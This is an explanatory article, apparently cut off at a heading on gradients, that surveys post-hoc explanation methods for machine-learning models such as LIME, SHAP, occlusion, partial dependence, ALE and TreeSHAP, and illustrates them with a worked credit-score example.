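# Post-hoc explanation methods for machine learning: why there are so many and why it is hard to choose one

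## What is a post-hoc explanation, and how are the methods sorted?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of what a machine-learning model does, produced after training without changing the model. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) have worked on methods for this since at least the 1990s. They have developed far more methods since deep learning became widespread, because many models now in use are too complex to understand by inspection.

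Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application, and a developer at the bank has to explain why to the applicant. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists 31 methods that work on tables such as loan records. More than twenty of them are post-hoc, and the list is limited mainly to recent work with usable code. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) collects more than 200 articles aimed at developing new methods. Even the overview articles are too numerous to read quickly, since *XAIR* (2023), a review of such reviews, covers 227 of them. The developer's choice of method matters because the methods often give different answers about the same prediction.

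### The basic terms

In machine learning, a model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes a list of features and returns a prediction. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025), in their draft technical specification on explainability, define a feature as a "measurable property of an object or event". They warn that the features a model receives may differ from what a user typed in, because the data can be processed first. For example, an applicant may enter a salary and a list of debts, while the model receives only the ratio of debt to salary. A prediction is whatever the model returns for one input, such as a credit score or the word "refuse", and it need not concern the future.

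Some models, called interpretable models, need no post-hoc method because a person can read them directly. Examples include a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Whether a model is interpretable depends partly on its size, since a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network and may also need a post-hoc method.

People usually call an unreadable model a "black box", but the phrase covers two situations, and ISO/IEC give each its own entry. With a closed box, outsiders can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box may be fully open to inspection and still make no sense, because millions of parameters do not add up to an intelligible reason. The bank's developer would face a closed box if the bank bought its scoring model from a vendor and could only send it queries. A neural network the bank trained itself would be an opaque box, because the developer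 could look at every weight and still not understand the scores.

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Bodria and colleagues give an invented example of a refusal, with attributions of 0.8 for age, 0.0 for income and −0.2 for education. Age contributed most to the refusal, income had no effect, and education counted slightly against it.

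To produce numbers like these, a method often has to compare the prediction with what the model would have returned if a feature were absent. But the model needs a value for every feature, so the method has to replace a person's income with another value, such as zero or the average income of past applicants. The reference input that supplies these stand-in values is called the baseline. Someone has to choose it, and the model doesn't determine which one to use.

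Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. (*XAIR* uses "fidelity" for much the same thing.) An explanation can sound right without being faithful. For example, a loan officer may accept that the model refused someone for low income when it actually relied on the postcode. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gathered more than thirty qualities that researchers have asked of explanations, including both faithfulness and persuasiveness. They define faithfulness more narrowly, as the capacity to select the truly relevant features. An explanation could meet that definition even if it badly misstates how much each feature matters.

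### Five ways to sort a method

Vilone and Longo's 2021 article sorts studies of explainable or interpretable machine learning by five criteria: stage, scope, the type of problem, the input data and the format of the output. Stage is whether the explanation is part of the model's design or comes after training. They split post-hoc methods further by how much access to the model each one needs. To find the studies, they searched Google Scholar and followed bibliographies until no new articles turned up, leaving out studies that only applied an existing method. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on 40 systematic reviews, keeps all five criteria and makes access a separate one.

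For post-hoc methods alone, stage is already settled. Access takes its place, and that again makes five axes.

Access comes first in practice because it can rule out methods before anyone considers their merits. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including the vendor's closed one. LIME is the standard example. A model-specific method needs the internals of one kind of model. Grad-CAM makes heat maps from the gradients and activations inside an image-recognition network, so it can't be used if the bank's model is a set of decision trees. Even a model-agnostic method may accept only some kinds of input, as Vilone and Longo noted in 2020.

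Scope is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant's loan, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole population. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) uses partial dependence plots as its global example. These plots show how the predicted outcome varies with a chosen feature across the entire dataset. The refused applicant presumably wants a local explanation, while a regulator looking for discrimination across thousands of loans has more use for a global one. Some researchers add a middle level, the cohort, for explanations that cover a group.

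The same kind of explanation takes a different form depending on whether the input data is a table, images, text or a time series. In Bodria and colleagues' scheme, a list of numbers for a table, a heat map over the pixels of an image and highlighted words in a sentence all serve the same purpose. Some forms of explanation don't apply to some types of data. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, for example, defines heat maps in a way that excludes tables.

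Methods are also sorted by the model's task, usually into classification, where the model picks a category, and regression, where it returns a number. A lender may do both with one model, by predicting a score (regression) and then applying a cut-off to "approve" or "refuse" (classification). The task affects which explanations a developer can ask for. For example, a counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. This applies directly to a refusal, but for a score someone must first choose a target. In Vilone and Longo's 2021 table of model-agnostic methods with numerical output, half of the fourteen entries are for classification only.

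They added the form of the output themselves, and it is the axis that the applicant will notice. They distinguish numbers, rules, text, visual displays and mixtures of these. One rule from their article, put into words, is that if the country is the USA and the age is above 28 and at most 37, then the salary is above 50,000. For text, they cite a system that justifies a bird's label by mentioning its white eye and long, pointy beak. They classify methods by what the reader receives, regardless of what the model is made of. For example, Feature Tweaking explains random forests, which consist of rules, but they file it under numbers because it returns the size of the shift that would move an input into another class.

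Their scheme has no separate category for examples, which other authors treat as a distinct form of explanation. An example-based method might show the applicant a typical successful application, or a near-copy of the applicant's own that the model would have approved. The contents of the ISO/IEC specification published in September 2025 include example-based explanations and interactive tools.

Bodria and colleagues illustrate the difference in form with invented explanations of loan decisions. One is the attribution that gives age a value of 0.8. Another is a rule that leads to "deny" if the applicant is under 40, has an income under 30,000 and has no more than a bachelor's degree. The third is a counterfactual rule that leads to "allow" if the applicant has an income above 40,000 and at least a bachelor's degree. An applicant could act on the counterfactual rule, but the attribution does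 not show how much more income would be enough, or whether more income would help at all.

A method's place on one axis does not determine its place on the others, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) stresses for stage, access and scope. So a developer can in principle describe the need first (a closed-box model, one applicant, tabular data, a yes-or-no decision, an explanation a layperson can read) and then look for methods that match.

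### The maps disagree

A developer who looks up these methods will find that the published classifications disagree. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. They share the basic splits (during or after training, agnostic or specific, local or global) but differ beyond those. Some sort methods by how they extract information, for example by altering inputs or reading gradients. Others sort by the type of result. A third group, which includes Vilone and Longo, uses separate dimensions, and a fourth mixes all of these in a single tree.

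As a result, one method appears under several headings. The table shows five of Speith's cases. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a model's prediction of a class, such as "zebra". DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are attribution methods for neural networks.

| Method | Where different taxonomies put it |
|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model; explanation by simplification; perturbation-based feature importance |
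| Counterfactual explanations | local explanation; example-based explanation |
| TCAV | concept model; meta-explanation |
| DeepLIFT | perturbation-based feature importance; leveraging the model's structure |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient-based feature importance; explaining with local perturbations |

Only some of these differences are real conflicts. "Surrogate model" and "explanation by simplification" both mean a simple model that imitates the complex one, so the disagreement in LIME's row is smaller than it looks. A counterfactual explanation can be both local and an example. The last two rows do conflict. McDermid and colleagues treat DeepLIFT as a perturbation method and Integrated Gradients as a gradient method, while Samek and Müller classify them the other way round. A developer who wanted a gradient method would therefore choose a different tool depending on which paper they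 read.

Speith's sample was small and, by Speith's own account, not systematic, so it shows that such conflicts exist but not how common they are. They are easy to find elsewhere, though. Vilone and Longo's 2021 table lists SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, as global, while *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists it as local. Bodria and colleagues mark it as both, which is the most useful label because SHAP gives every prediction its own numbers, which people then pool over a dataset. Labels on the access axis are also inconsistent. The 2021 table of model-agnostic methods includes TreeExplainer, which the accompanying text describes as specific to tree-based models. Both Bodria and colleagues and Vilone and Longo's 2020 review label layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as model-agnostic, though it traces a prediction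 back through the model layer by layer and therefore needs a model with layers.

A wrong branch in a taxonomy is a more serious problem than a wrong label, because it can hide a whole family of methods. Speith's strongest criticism is that two of the mixed taxonomies leave local and visual explanations out of the model-specific branch. Speith sees no basis for this, since gradient methods, which are model-specific, routinely produce a heat map for a single image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* reports that most of the methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local, a combination that both taxonomies omit, so they would serve pathologists badly.

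Sokol and Flach proposed over thirty dimensions for describing a method, but Speith objects that nobody can keep an overview of so many. Speith would rather add two dimensions, how a method works and what it returns, to the core ones, and let a method belong to several categories at once. That seems right, but Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the field's definitions fragmented. Some authors hold that every interpretable model is explainable, some hold that every explainable model is interpretable, and others use the two words interchangeably. Zhong also points to hybrid methods that can fit several categories, such as counterfactuals guided by an attribution method.

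The bank's developer can therefore safely use the five axes as questions to ask about a method. The labels in any one published table are less reliable, and are worth checking against a description of how the method works.

### A credit score to test the methods on

With a real black box, nobody can simply look up whether an explanation is right. A formula small enough to work out by hand makes that easier, and the same one will serve throughout. Let the bank's model compute a credit score from three features:

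f = 2·x1 + 3·x1·x2²

Here x1 is the applicant's income, x2 is the number of years in the current job, and x3 is the wealth of the neighbourhood. All three are scaled from 0 to 1. The formula contains no x3, so the model ignores neighbourhood wealth. In the bank's data, however, x3 always equals x1, so people with high incomes always live in rich neighbourhoods. Someone who saw only the bank's records and the scores could not tell whether the model was using income or neighbourhood wealth.

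The applicant has the values (1, 1, 1), and the score is 2 + 3 = 5. That is the highest score the formula allows, so this is not the person whose loan the bank refused, but these values keep the arithmetic short. Every method has to determine how much income, years in the job and neighbourhood wealth each contributed to that 5.

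## How do methods that see only inputs and outputs work?

A developer can find out what income contributed to the applicant's score of 5 without looking inside the model by changing or removing the income and comparing the scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods are versions of this procedure. They differ in how they remove a feature, what they measure (such as one prediction or the model's error over a whole dataset), and how they turn the measurements into a result.

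In the credit example, the baseline is 0 for all three features, so removing a feature sets it to 0. Neighbourhood wealth never changes the score, which leaves four cases.

| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| income (x1) | 2 |
| years in the job (x2) | 0 |
| income and years | 5 |

The formula multiplies years in the job by income, so years add nothing on their own but add 3 points once income is included. The attribution methods below differ mostly in which feature they credit with those 3 points.

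### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature, leaves the rest alone and records how far the score falls:

occlusion(i) = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Without income, the score drops from 5 to 0, so income gets 5. Without years in the job, it drops from 5 to 2, so years in the job gets 3. Neighbourhood wealth gets 0. These values add up to 8, although there are only 5 points to explain, because income and years in the job each get full credit for the 3 points that need them both.

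Occlusion comes from image recognition. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering parts of a picture with a grey square and monitoring the classifier's output, to check whether the network had located the object or was using the background. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sets out a procedure that runs the model once on the intact image and once for each mask, then adds the relative drop in the score to the pixels under that mask. This takes little computation, but someone has to choose the mask. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes, from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels, and selects 35×35 as a good trade-off between sharp and smooth maps.

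Occlusion can also give features too little credit. Suppose another bank's model gives 1 point to anyone who has a high income or lives in a rich neighbourhood, so that f = max(x1, x3). For an applicant with both, removing either feature leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both features 0, even though the model uses nothing else. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated features can similarly matter a great deal as a group but get values near zero when removed one at a time.

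### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, deals with both problems. It adds the features one after another and averages over every possible order. If income comes first, it adds 2 and years then add 3. If years come first, they add 0 and income then adds 5. Income therefore gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and years get (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, which sum to the score. (In the either-or model above, income and neighbourhood would get half a point each.)

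The general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Other researchers had already used Shapley values on models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. Their main theorem concerns explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. Only Shapley values, they showed, satisfy three conditions together:

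- the numbers, plus a constant for the empty case, sum to the prediction;
- a missing feature gets nothing;
- if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its number does not fall.

The theorem is a strong reason to prefer Shapley values once the scores in the table are fixed. It can't justify those scores, which depend on the baseline, or show whether an even split of the 3 shared points is what the applicant wants to know. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, but they acknowledge that the choice among such properties may depend on the use.

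The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Three features have 8 combinations, 20 have more than a million, and 30 have more than a billion. One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this works for small or nearly linear models, but that a regression from LIME gives much more accurate estimates for more complicated ones.

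### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small surrogate model around one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

1. Write the input as a row of ones, one for each part a person would recognise: a feature, a word, or a patch of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies by switching some of the ones to zeros, and turn each copy back into an input the model accepts.
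3. Record the model's output for every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to these results, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z′ is a row of ones and zeros and z is the matching input. D is a distance, σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of words.

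LIME can reveal flaws in a model that its accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of held-out examples right. For one post, LIME showed that the prediction relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

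The LIME paper also describes two ways the method can fail. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful, though LIME can report how well the fit matched its samples. The recognisable parts LIME uses may also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint over the whole picture, which no set of patches can express.

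### One setting that moves the answer

A simplified version of LIME suits the credit example. It uses every combination of present and absent features, has no penalty, and halves a copy's weight for each feature removed. The intact applicant has weight 1, a copy with one feature removed has weight 1/2, and a copy with two removed has weight 1/4. LIME's own formula gives these weights when the width σ is about 1.2 and D is the straight-line distance between rows of ones and zeros, because D² is then the number of features removed.

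If the factor is λ, weighting the copies this way has the same effect as drawing them at random, with each feature present independently with probability p = 1/(1 + λ). A feature's fitted coefficient is its average effect over those copies. Income adds 2 points when years are absent and 5 when they are present, so its coefficient is 2 + 3p. Years add 0 points when income is absent and 3 when it is present, so their coefficient is 3p.

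| Weight factor λ | Presence probability p | Income | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 10/11 | 4.73 | 2.73 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | approaching 5 | approaching 3 |

The fit gives the Shapley answer when the factor is 1 and approaches the occlusion answer as the factor goes to 0. A factor of one half gives (4, 2), which matches neither. So a developer who changes the width of the neighbourhood, or leaves it at a default, may be choosing between two well-known methods without realising it. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves more generally that LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all fit a linear model by squared error and differ only in the neighbourhood.

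The match with Shapley at λ = 1 is partly a coincidence. Covert and colleagues show that equal weights produce the Banzhaf value, which averages over all sets of features, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses the same equivalence to estimate Banzhaf values quickly. The two values agree here because only two features interact. For the product of three features, x1·x2·x3, with all three equal to 1, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, while the Banzhaf values are 1/4 each and sum to only 3/4.

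*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates the Banzhaf and Shapley values through p, the probability that each other feature is present. The Banzhaf value is a feature's average effect at p = 1/2, and the Shapley value averages that effect over all p from 0 to 1. In the credit example, the effect of income is 2 + 3p, which is linear in p, so both values are 3.5. For the three-way product, the effect is p², so the Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the Shapley value is 1/3.

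### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values for any model. For a copy that keeps s of the d features, the answer is

π(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to pick s features out of d. The weight is infinite for the empty copy and the full one, which forces the fit to match both scores exactly. In the credit example the constant must therefore be 0 and the two coefficients must sum to 5. The remaining copies pull income towards 2 and years towards 0. That leaves 3 points over, and because the two copies have equal weight, least squares splits them evenly, for (3.5, 1.5) again.

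These weights are very different from LIME's. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME would give the copy that keeps one feature almost the lowest weight, because it is so far from the original.

KernelSHAP runs this regression on a random sample of copies. Each copy helps estimate every feature's value, so the method is more efficient than sampling orders separately for each feature. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), programs can replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million, and the estimate approaches the true Shapley values as the sample grows.

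### Methods for a whole dataset

Global explanations need data as well as a model. Suppose the bank has four equally common kinds of past applicant, one for each combination of income (0 or 1) and years (0 or 1). Neighbourhood wealth equals income, as before. The scores are 0, 0, 2 and 5, and for simplicity we assume the model is exactly right about all four.

**Permutation importance** measures how much worse the predictions get when someone shuffles one column of the data:

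importance(j) = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the data intact

Shuffling the income column gives half the applicants, on average, the wrong income. Their scores are then off by 2 if they have no years in the job and by 5 otherwise. The squared errors, 4 and 25, average 14.5, and because only half the applicants are affected, the importance of income is 7.25. The same calculation gives 2.25 for years in the job and 0 for neighbourhood wealth. The units are squared score points, so the 7.25 isn't comparable with a Shapley value of 3.5.

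*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) traces permutation importance to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests. The method needs the true outcomes as well as the model, and it calls the model once per row for each feature and each repeat of the shuffle. With 10,000 rows, 30 features and ten repeats, that is 3 million calls.

**Partial dependence**, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows the direction of an effect as well as its size. The developer sets one feature to the same value x for everybody, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

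PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, other features of applicant i)

With everyone's income at 0 the average score is 0. With everyone's income at 1 it is (2 + 5 + 2 + 5)/4 = 3.5. The same calculation for years gives a rise from 1 to 2.5, and for neighbourhood wealth a flat line. (The rises of 3.5 and 1.5 equal the Shapley values only because each feature is present for half of these applicants.)

Averaging also hides differences between applicants here. Half of the applicants in the data would gain 2 points from more income and the other half would gain 5, so none would gain the average of 3.5. Individual conditional expectation plots would show this difference because they draw a separate curve for each applicant.

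**Accumulated local effects** (ALE) replace the big jumps of partial dependence with small steps. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, cuts the feature's range into K intervals. For each person, the model scores a copy with the feature at the upper edge of that person's interval and a copy with it at the lower edge. The differences, averaged within each interval and added up from left to right, form the curve:

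ALE(x) = Σ over intervals up to x of the average [ f(upper edge, rest) − f(lower edge, rest) ]

minus a constant that centres it. Take an applicant whose income and neighbourhood wealth are both 0.43. With intervals of 0.1, ALE tries incomes of 0.4 and 0.5 for this person, where partial dependence would try everything from 0 to 1. ALE is also cheaper. It needs two calls per person however fine the grid, against K calls for partial dependence, so with 50 intervals it needs a twenty-fifth as many.

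Apley tested partial dependence and ALE on a decision tree with 100 leaves, fitted to 200 points with two nearly equal features and a true response of x1 + x2². For small values of x1, the partial dependence curve was much too high because it averaged in predictions from a corner with no data, where the tree badly overestimated the response. The ALE curves stayed close to the true shapes.

When a model multiplies features together, it is harder to say what the correct curve is. For the product x1·x2 of two standard normal features with correlation ρ, the partial dependence curve for x1 is flat, while the ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x1² − 1). Apley does not call either curve right and advises against reading single-feature curves alone when interactions are strong.

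### Rules and counterfactuals

Some model-agnostic methods return statements instead of numbers. The two kinds described below explain a decision, so in this example the bank approves anyone who scores at least 4. The applicant scores 5 and gets the loan.

Anchors, which Bodria and colleagues list as a 2018 method by Ribeiro and others, looks for conditions that hold the decision in place. The precision of a rule is the share of altered inputs satisfying it that get the same decision as the original:

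precision(A) = P( decision(z) = decision(x), given that z satisfies A )

The search adds conditions until the precision passes a target such as 95%, then selects the passing rule that covers the most cases. If the altered inputs come from the bank's four kinds of applicant, a rule with no conditions has a precision of 25%, since only one kind in four gets approved. Adding either "income is 1" or "years are 1" raises the precision to 50%, and adding both raises it to 100%. The anchor is therefore "if income is 1 and years are 1, approve", which does not include neighbourhood wealth.

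This rule covers a quarter of the applicants. With more features, or for an applicant closer to the threshold, the search may have to keep adding conditions until the rule covers almost no one else. Every candidate rule needs its own sample of model calls, so the amount of computation is hard to predict. The precision also holds only for the distribution the altered inputs were drawn from.

A counterfactual explanation looks for the nearest input with a different outcome:

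minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) giving the other decision

In practice a program often minimises λ·(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′), where y is the target score and λ (unrelated to the weight factor above) sets how strictly the search must reach it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They wanted counterfactuals to accompany favourable decisions as well as refusals, and to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

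The bank approved this applicant's loan, so the counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a refusal. If years in the job had been 0.81 instead of 1, the score would have been 2 + 3·0.81² ≈ 3.97, and the bank would have refused. If only income changed, it would have to fall slightly further, to just under 0.8.

Whether 0.81 years is the *nearest* counterfactual depends on the distance d. It is the nearest if d adds up the changes, because the best solution then changes only years. With straight-line distance, a small change to both features is closer. Income 0.91 and years 0.89 give a score of about 3.98 at a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for changing years alone. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance open and suggest giving several counterfactuals, since the smallest change may involve something a person cannot alter. When the model is a closed box, the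 search works by trial and error, and nobody can say in advance how many calls to the model it will take.

### Inputs that never occur

In the bank's data, neighbourhood wealth always equals income. When occlusion sets the applicant's income to 0, it sends the model the input (0, 1, 1), a person with no income in the richest neighbourhood. The bank has never seen such a person. Shapley values, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence also create unrealistic inputs like this one. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in medical data produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

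The credit formula contains no x3, so in this case the odd inputs do no harm. But the bank might have ended up with a different model:

f* = 2·x1 + 3·x1·x2² + 10·(x3 − x1)

For every past applicant the last term is zero, so both models give the same scores. Occlusion on f* gives income a value of 5 − 10 = −5, years 3, and neighbourhood wealth 5 − (−5) = 10, which makes it look as if the applicant got a good score despite a high income. These values are faithful to f*, but they depend on how it scores applicants who do not exist.

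How much this matters depends on the model. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 observations with ten features and known coefficients, and gave two features a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked that pair above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. With a linear model, the order was correct. The errors come from extrapolation. A tree predicting far from any data averages points that may be nothing like the shuffled input. *TRIP* (2025) also finds inflated importance for correlated features in its own simulations.

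However, linear models are not always safe. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted three models to Boston house prices. The most accurate was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. For a house with a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax feature a value of 448. Some of the altered copies used to compute that value had predicted prices around −1000. The random forest fitted to the same data was affected far less, probably because a tree can only return averages of prices in its training data, while a product can grow very large for an impossible combination of feature values.

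The usual remedy is to keep altered inputs realistic. Borgonovo and colleagues predict a feature from all the others and shuffle only the part the prediction doesn't explain, after a transformation that keeps values in range. In the Boston regression, this reduced the importance of a zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72.

But this changes what the number means. In the credit data, neighbourhood wealth predicts income perfectly, so the shuffling leaves income unchanged and its importance is zero, although the formula depends heavily on it. Retraining the model without income, one of the alternatives Hooker and Mentch recommend, would also give zero, because the new model could use neighbourhood wealth instead. Such measures show what a feature adds beyond the others, which is useful to someone deciding what data to collect, but the applicant wanted to know what the model used. *Measuring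 Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two approaches often give drastically different results for correlated features and that each has serious shortcomings. The same choice exists for Shapley values, between marginal and conditional versions.

A bank that has not yet chosen a model could report a range for how much a model relies on a feature. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes computing the highest and lowest reliance among all models that predict about equally well. For the credit data, that range would be wide, since f and f* fit the records equally well.

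### What wide applicability costs

The first drawback of methods that work on any model is noise. Suppose the developer estimates the Shapley value of income by drawing random orders. Each order gives either 2 or 5, so the average of 100 orders typically differs from the true 3.5 by about 0.15, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. LIME has the same problem, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fits. Han and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, LIME programs do not check the surrogate on separate samples, so it can overfit a small set of copies.

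More samples reduce the noise but take time. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining each prediction of an image network took about 10 minutes. If a vendor's closed model needs a fifth of a second per query, 5,000 queries take nearly 17 minutes for one applicant. KernelSHAP can need many more queries, because it often fills in absent features from a set of past applicants instead of one baseline. With 2,000 copies and 100 past applicants, one explanation takes 200,000 queries. Methods that can read the model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees or gradients for neural networks, avoid most of this computation.

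However much computing is used, the results still depend on how a method simulates an absent feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also list real examples and blurred images among the common baselines, and conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. In the credit example, if an absent feature takes the average value of 0.5 instead of 0, the score with every feature absent is 1.375, which leaves 3.625 points to explain. The Shapley values become about 1.94 for income and 1.69 for years in the job, so years account for 47% of the explained points, compared with 30% under the all-zero baseline.

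## How do methods that read the model's internals work?

If the bank trained its own model, the developer doesn't have to send it thousands of altered versions of an applicant's data. A program can follow the branches of the model's decision trees, or use calculus to trace a neural network's output back to its inputs. Trees need a different method from networks because a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't show which features matter.

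### TreeSHAP

Many models for tables are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. Shapley values add up in the same way, so a program can compute them for each tree and sum the results. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) presents an algorithm for this, TreeSHAP. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, explain it by starting with a slow version:

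1. Choose a set of features to count as present.
2. Start at the top of the tree. Where a split uses a present feature, take the applicant's branch.
3. Where a split uses an absent feature, take both branches and average the results, giving each branch a weight equal to its share of the training examples.
4. Repeat this for every set of features, and put the results into the Shapley formula.

The time this takes grows with T·L·M·2^M, for T trees with up to L leaves and M features. The fast version goes down each tree once for all the sets of features together. At each node, it tracks the share of sets that would reach it, separately for each set size, because the Shapley formula weights sets differently depending on their size. The time then grows with T·L·D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. With 30 features and a depth of 6, M·2^M is about 32 billion and D² is 36.

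TreeSHAP doesn't sample, so its values have no sampling noise. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that low-noise sampling on a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features would have taken almost 2 days of processor time for the basic explanations and more than 3 years for the interactions between pairs of features.

The algorithm is still getting faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) computes Shapley values by averaging over p, the presence probability from the comparison with Banzhaf values. Eight well-chosen values of p are enough for the precision that the software reports. On an ordinary processor, the method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the older algorithm across 12 benchmark models. The tree library XGBoost has merged the code.

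### Two settings, two answers

TreeSHAP can define an absent feature in two ways, and its results are exact only for the definition used. The steps above describe the *path-dependent* setting, which uses the training counts stored in the tree. The *interventional* setting fills in absent features from a background dataset of past applicants, with one run per row, and averages the results. Each run is quick because a path through the tree works like a logical AND, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows. For one applicant and one background row, only one combination of present features leads to a given leaf, so the program doesn't need to try the others.

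A small example shows how far apart the settings can be. Suppose the bank has ten past applicants, and income and years in the job usually go together. Four have neither, four have both, one has only income and one has only years. The credit scores are 0 without income, 2 with income alone and 5 with both. One tree can produce these scores by splitting on income first, and another by splitting on years first. The two trees compute the same function, but TreeSHAP can explain our applicant's 5 in three ways:

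| Setting and tree | Income | Years |
|---|---|---|
| path-dependent, income split first | 2.35 | 0.45 |
| path-dependent, years split first | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| interventional, either tree | 1.90 | 0.90 |

Each row sums to 2.8, the applicant's score minus the average of 2.2. The path-dependent rows differ because the two trees handle an unknown income differently. For someone with a long time in the job, the income-first tree averages over all ten applicants, half of whom have no income, and returns 2.5. The years-first tree has already narrowed the data to the five applicants with a long time in the job, four of whom have income, so it returns 4.

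A real lender could get different explanations from path-dependent TreeSHAP for two trees that compute the same function. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, who work at the lender Discover Financial Services, built two such trees in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). The trees' splits are almost equally good, so training could plausibly produce either one. The top-ranked feature differed between the trees for at least 27% of the data points. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees, for which one feature's SHAP values have opposite signs.

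For a developer who wants to know what the model computes, the interventional setting looks better, since it gives equivalent models the same explanation. However, it still scores impossible applicants when features are correlated, and its running time grows with the size of the background dataset. Wettenstein and colleagues say the path-dependent setting is the most widely used in practice because it is efficient, despite its inconsistency. Users can also select a setting without meaning to, which may change the reason an applicant is given. According to SHAP's documentation, the default since version 0.47 is interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise.

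Restricting the method to an even narrower kind of model removes part of this trade-off. The CatBoost library builds symmetric trees, in which all splits on the same level test the same condition. Filom and colleagues used this symmetry to compute interventional values for every leaf in advance from the whole training set, so that a program only has to look them up afterwards.

### Gradients

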